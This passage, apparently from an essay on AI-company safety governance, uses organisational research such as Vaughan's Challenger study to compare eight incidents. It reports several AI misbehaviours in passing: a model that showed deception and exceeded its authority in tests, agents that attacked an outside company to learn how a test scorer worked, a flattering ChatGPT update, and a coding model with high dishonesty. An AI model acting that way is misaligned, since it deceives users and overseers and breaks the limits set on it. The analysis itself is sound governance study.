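| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | An unnamed team, on-call staff, security responders | Security: an intrusion to contain and repair | Responders took a service offline, but tests resumed two days later | Severity triggers, a 30-minute rule, clearer decision rights |
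| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff who ran the safety tests | Frontier safety: deception and exceeding authority | Yes, and OpenAI cancelled the release | A published standard for each stage of use |

Employees noticed the problem early in six of the eight cases. The exceptions are Copilot, where the reports came from outside, and Grok, where no internal objection is public. But only Anthropic with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6.1 Astra acted on the concern before anyone outside the company was harmed. In both cases, formal tests had demonstrated the problem before release. In the other four cases, employees had impressions, objections or alerts.

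This pattern is suggestive but weak. If formal test results made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 15 chance that the two models held back were the two with such results. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because anyone can find several patterns in a table this small. Half the cases come from OpenAI, and most became public because something went wrong or because the company announced a decision. Outsiders would probably never hear of a bad launch that staff quietly stopped.

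Someone at each company could have stopped the work, but the people who noticed the problem usually had to persuade someone else to stop it. Research on organisations gives several reasons why such attempts fail.

### Departments that interpret the same facts differently

Dougherty (1992), in *Interpretive Barriers to Successful Product Innovation in Large Firms*, examined how people developing new products make sense of their work. They had to combine knowledge of the technology with knowledge of the market, but each department interpreted the product through its own "thought world", a set of shared assumptions. The firm's established routines for developing products also made it harder for departments to learn from one another. Successful innovators overcame both obstacles.

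The flattering ChatGPT update fits this account fairly well. When testers said the model felt slightly off, a product manager could take this as an opinion about style, which users in the A/B test had just contradicted. The Model Behavior team took the same observation to mean that the model had a fault. The launch process widened this difference because it included ratings and usage but no test for flattery, so the testers had no number to set against the product team's.

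However, Dougherty was explaining why firms struggle to develop commercially viable products, whereas users liked the ChatGPT update. A company can combine its departments' knowledge perfectly and still decide that popularity matters more than a tester's doubts. It is also uncertain how much thought worlds affect decisions. Twenty-seven years after Dougherty's paper, *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment* (Weeth, Prigge and Homburg, 2019), a study of why managers keep spending on failing projects, described the debate over departments' influence on such decisions as ongoing.

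### Unfamiliar terms, differing meanings and conflicting interests

Some disagreements remain even after people understand each other. In *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries*, an ethnographic study of four departments that depended on one another to make a high-volume product, Carlile (2002) found that knowledge was "localized, embedded, and invested" in each department. "Invested" matters most here because people who have built their work on certain knowledge stand to lose something if a colleague's finding makes it obsolete.

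*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) developed this into a framework that matches each obstacle between departments with a remedy. The examples in the table apply the framework to AI companies.

| Obstacle | Carlile's term | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar terms | Syntactic boundary | Transfer: agree on a vocabulary and pass the information on | A manager hears that "the evaluations are finished" and thinks someone has judged the risk |
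| Differing meanings | Semantic boundary | Translation: work out what the information implies for the other group | Security staff see a compromised server where an alignment researcher might see a learned habit |
| Conflicting interests | Pragmatic boundary | Transformation: negotiate, and change what each group knows and does | Child-safety staff object to a kind of chatbot that a product team wants to build |

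Ariadne's *Limits to Information Transfer* explains that sending messages is enough when people share a lot of context and little is new. When knowledge gained in one field creates problems for another, the groups have to find out how they depend on each other and agree on a trade-off.

Meta's romantic chatbots are the clearest example of conflicting interests. Antigone Davis, the head of safety, wrote that underage romantic characters sexualised minors. A shared definition of risk would have changed little, because her objection was already clear. Accepting it fully would have meant giving up a product that colleagues were working on, and according to New Mexico's court filing, Mark Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions.

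The remedy in Carlile's framework fits Meta less well. The four departments he observed needed one another to make their product, so each had something to bargain with. The working-paper version of the framework uses the example of a car company developing a new engineering tool, where the groups also had to work together. Meta's child-safety staff had nothing comparable to bargain with, because the company could build and launch a chatbot without their agreement. The children who would use it had the most to lose, and they took no part in the negotiation.

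The Tumbler Ridge case is harder to classify because the investigators' recommendation is not public. OpenAI's more flexible criteria could prevent a misunderstanding about whether a credible threat must also be imminent, but they would do much less to restrain an executive worried about publicity, the motive the plaintiffs allege and OpenAI denies.

### Cooperation without agreement

Teams can often work together without agreeing on what risk means. In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, researched how species form and how the environment affects evolution, and relied on amateur collectors, hired field hands, university administrators and the museum's founder, Annie Alexander, an amateur naturalist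 who contributed more than 20,000 specimens. These people had different reasons for taking part, and Star and Griesemer argue that they could cooperate successfully without consensus.

The groups were able to work together for two reasons. Grinnell wrote precise rules for collecting and describing animals, so specimens from different collectors were comparable. The groups also shared what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, such as the terrain of California and standardised forms. These are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

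Microsoft's red team uses a threat model that works much like a standardised form. A security engineer can enter an attacker and an outdated component, and a psychologist can enter a user in distress and a poorly trained chatbot. Neither has to accept the other's idea of risk, and the product team receives both findings in the same format. This is probably easier than persuading them to share one definition.

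But even when teams use a common form to report findings, their company can still give one kind of harm priority over another. Microsoft accepts reports about security flaws and harmful content through the same online portal, but its Copilot bounty pays only for security flaws.

A shared document can also hide a disagreement that people should discuss. Three departments at Meta approved its chatbot standard, perhaps partly because the word "acceptable" was vague enough for lawyers and engineers to read it differently. It does no harm if a bird in a museum means one thing to a collector and another to a biologist, but a rule about children can do harm if the people who approve it and the people who apply it understand it differently.

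Star and Griesemer admit to a managerial bias. They tell the director's and sponsor's stories much more fully than the collectors'. OpenAI's postmortems have a similar bias, describing what the company learned and promised in far more detail than what the testers or on-call staff thought at the time.

### How warnings become acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had objected the night before to launching in cold weather. A presidential commission later portrayed NASA's managers as having ignored the engineers and broken rules to stay on schedule.

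The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with the same explanation but abandoned it. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews. After about a year, she discovered that supposed rule violations had followed NASA's rules. She concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

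She called what happened the normalisation of deviance: people at NASA came to accept a known fault that would have alarmed outsiders. Three factors together explain it:

- **Production of culture:** when a shuttle returned with damaged O-rings, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger. They analysed it, redefined it as an acceptable risk and flew again. Each safe return supported the decision, and the first acceptance became a precedent for later ones.
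- **Culture of production:** budget cuts and a busy launch schedule made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem normal. One manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a parachute failure meant losing an expensive booster.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of work hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew about the damage. Arguments that took a day at the lowest level of review shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

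Structural secrecy fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely. The OpenAI leaders who handled the compromised server did not know about the message board that other responders had already found, whereas senior people at NASA knew the basic fact but received a simplified account of what it meant. The Tumbler Ridge case may have involved something similar if the person who made the final decision read only a summary of the conversations.

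It is less certain whether OpenAI's staff also normalised deviance. NASA's engineers reached their conclusions over nearly a decade of flights and wrote an analysis each time. OpenAI received its warnings within seven weeks, and different people dealt with them. On-call staff may have treated scanning as normal in a hacking test, but OpenAI has published no analysis in which they accepted the risk and used that decision as a precedent.

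A closer parallel is xAI's decision to release its coding model even though the model's dishonesty rate was above the company's limit. xAI gave reasons, and its framework allowed exceptions. NASA had a similar procedure called a waiver, a signed document that allowed an exception after extra review. The commission mistook waivers for a way of ignoring rules. Vaughan argues that an organisation can follow its procedure each time and still gradually become less safe. One exception does not prove that this is happening at xAI, but it could become a precedent for the next model.

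Meta's child-safety staff never came to regard romantic characters for minors as normal, so Vaughan's explanation does not fit them. They objected to the characters, but some of their objections failed.

In the Challenger case, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who warned about the cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade managers that it was unsafe to fly. The testers who disliked the ChatGPT update faced the same difficulty. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof for its most severe alerts.

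Vaughan's research also shows why the evidence in the AI cases needs to be read carefully. Fifteen working engineers joined the discussion the night before the launch, but only the seven who had opposed launching testified to the commission. The commission also emphasized an engineer's memo that warned of "catastrophe". At NASA, this was an official category for the consequences of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. The engineer's colleagues did not read the memo as an unusually strong warning.

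The phrases that plaintiffs quote from OpenAI's investigators and that New Mexico quotes from Meta's staff could mislead outsiders in the same way. A reader can't tell from a few words whether "credible threat" expressed alarm or was a standard label that reviewers applied to dozens of accounts a week. None of the companies has published anything close to the records that Vaughan used.

### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

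Several researchers have interviewed people whose job is to make AI systems fairer, safer or more transparent, work that companies often call responsible AI. The interviewees describe having little authority more often than they describe confused definitions.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects in industry. The most common difficulties were a lack of accountability, badly informed trade-offs, incentives that conflicted with the work, and companies that reacted only to outside pressure. Meta reacted the same way when it removed its rules allowing romantic conversations with children only after a reporter asked about them. Participants at a workshop on the early findings recommended that people at several levels of a company be able to veto a decision.

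Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, reached a similar conclusion from a qualitative study of AI ethics workers. The workers' companies often did not put their policies into practice. Because the companies prioritised products and performance metrics, the workers had to rely on personal influence instead of formal authority, and could face high personal risk when they pressed a concern. That risk may be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds.

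Written promises to protect staff who speak up vary widely and provide little information about a company's products. In their study scoring safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitments on speaking up. They gave OpenAI 25%, partly because its whistleblower policy did not promise to protect staff from retaliation.

*Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on the experiences of people who red-team generative AI, finds that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities affect how well they can do this work. This is relevant to Microsoft, where the red team finds problems and product teams decide how to fix them.

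*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) supports the view that interpretation matters too. At one technology organisation in 2023, the researchers sat in on three meetings of the governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had planned to improve templates and checklists, but found a more basic problem in that many practitioners felt disconnected from the process or resisted it. As the title suggests, a better form won't help a developer who doesn't think the rules apply to their model. The researchers warn against generalising from one organisation.

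*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest summary, covering 161 studies. It reports that more practitioners know about responsible AI, companies have made it a more routine part of the job, and use of toolkits and guidelines has grown. But staff still often lack training and support from their organisations, and the available tools don't fit particular products well. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access to the subject and also a stake in it.

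These studies have several limits as evidence about the eight cases:

- **Small samples:** the 106 interview studies in the review had an average of 27 participants. Even with a random sample of that size, a finding that half of them had met a problem would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.
- **One side of the dispute:** people who work on ethics may blame management for failures that a product manager would explain differently. Few chief executives sit for such interviews.
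- **Little evidence on causes:** only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so the research can't show whether a veto or a better definition would have changed a decision.
- **Place and time:** about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. The review covers work published up to August 2025, before most of the events in the eight cases.

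Responsible-AI staff also don't exactly match any of the four teams compared here. Someone who audits a hiring tool for bias may know little about how a company tests a model's hacking ability.

### Companies' public language about safety

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 public documents, made up of the top 25 search results for each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They included blog posts, help pages and opinion pieces. The study used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language supports or conceals power. Two of the researchers developed the coding scheme together on samples, and one then applied it to the full set.

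They found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. The companies also presented safety as a continuing process that they could not complete before release. OpenAI, for example, wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". That is true, and the company's experience with the flattering update supports it, but it can also become an excuse for not running a simple test, such as one for flattery.

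De and colleagues conclude that the companies invited others to take part but kept the power to set priorities. But one of their own examples is Google's argument that leaving companies to set standards for some highly consequential uses of AI "would be undemocratic". De and colleagues reply that Google strengthened its claim to govern everything else by treating these uses as exceptional. That is possible, but by that reasoning almost any statement in favour of regulation could count as evidence that a company wants power.

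*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, makes the related criticism that the company's executives drew attention to catastrophic risks and away from nearer concerns such as job losses. The division of labour among safety teams gives this view some support, since a framework for catastrophes would not cover wrong medicine doses or Grok's images. But OpenAI has also published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, which is a current harm.

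Public texts can't show what staff believed, which arguments they heard or why an executive chose one option. De and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their interpretations do not generalise. Their search terms included "responsibility", "accountability" and "safety", which partly explains how often these themes appear in the results. They collected the documents by July 2025. They left out Microsoft because most of its material was for business customers, and the sample did not include Meta or xAI either, so the study has no direct evidence on three of the eight cases.

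### Whether power explains more than misunderstanding

The main objection to explaining these cases by different meanings of risk is that people mostly understood each other. Meta's executives knew why child-safety staff objected, and OpenAI's managers knew that some testers disliked the update. At both companies, the people with doubts lacked the authority to act on them, and those who did have it had commercial reasons to go ahead.

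Formal safety policies may not change this. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) found that the framework calls for evaluating only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. If a chief executive can overrule a safety policy, the policy's definition of risk matters less than what the chief executive wants.

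The objection also applies to how a company chooses its definition, since that choice may itself reflect commercial interests. OpenAI's product team had made return visits an important measure before it tested the update. xAI decided that its framework would cover mass deaths but not intimate images. An apparent misunderstanding between teams may therefore begin with an executive's decision about what to count. Vaughan's work supports this part of the objection, because political decisions about NASA's budget had made efficiency the measure of success long before anyone discussed the O-rings.

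Dougherty's later research also moved towards power. *Sustained product innovation in large, mature organizations* (Dougherty and Hardy, 1996) examined 15 firms with an average of 54,000 employees. New products suffered because innovators lacked the power to connect them with the firm's resources, processes and strategy. Dougherty and Hardy recommended that such firms change their systems of power. If the same is true of AI companies, safety staff need vetoes and budgets more than a common vocabulary.

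One difficulty with this objection is that commercial incentives can seem to explain any outcome. A company might launch a risky product to earn revenue, or hold it back to avoid lawsuits or reassure investors. OpenAI launched the flattering update in April 2025 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. By then it had better tests of its models' conduct, but it also faced more lawsuits and the consequences of the Hugging Face intrusion. The two decisions therefore don't show whether better measurement or stronger reasons for caution made the difference.

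Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the Challenger launch, made the opposite complaint about Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." An explanation based entirely on culture can hide the fact that managers chose to launch, even if their training and routines made the decision feel normal.

It is fairer to compare the cases by imagining one change at a time. In the first change, everyone in a case understands the danger in the same way but has no more authority than before. In the second, the worried people have a veto, while everyone's understanding stays the same. The answers below are judgements based on the public evidence.

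| Case | Same understanding, no new authority | A veto, no new understanding | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot reports | Little change; the rule was clear | Microsoft would have accepted the reports | Power, though Microsoft's rule is defensible |
| Flattering update | OpenAI might have waited | OpenAI might have waited, if the testers were confident enough | Both |
| Tumbler Ridge | Depends on whether investigators found the threat imminent | The police would have heard in June 2025 | Unclear; power if the plaintiffs are right |
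| Grok's images | Little change if xAI wanted the feature to attract users, as two states allege | Unknown; no internal objection is public | Power, if the allegations are true |
| Meta's chatbots | Little change; executives had heard the objections | No romantic characters under 18 | Power |
| Hugging Face, 5 July | Staff would probably have examined the model before restarting | Little change; responders thought they had repaired the fault | Meaning and missing information |
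| Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra | No change | No change | Neither; the companies acted on the concern |

Meta is the strongest case for the power explanation, because its staff stated the harm plainly and senior executives could overrule them. Some caution is still needed because the state selected the messages used as evidence, and Zuckerberg did accept some of the proposed limits.

The Hugging Face intrusion best supports the view that meaning and information matter. Responders had the authority to take a service offline and did so. Nobody stood to earn money from agents attacking an outside company to learn how a test scorer worked. A veto would not have helped the responders on 5 July, because they would have used it on the server, not the model. However, OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart or whether that person was under pressure to finish the tests.

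The on-call advice of 27 June was a different problem, because those responders already knew about the message board and the scanning. Neither more authority nor a common vocabulary would have changed their advice. They needed a stricter standard for stopping, and a company can set one only by deciding in advance how many false alarms it will tolerate.
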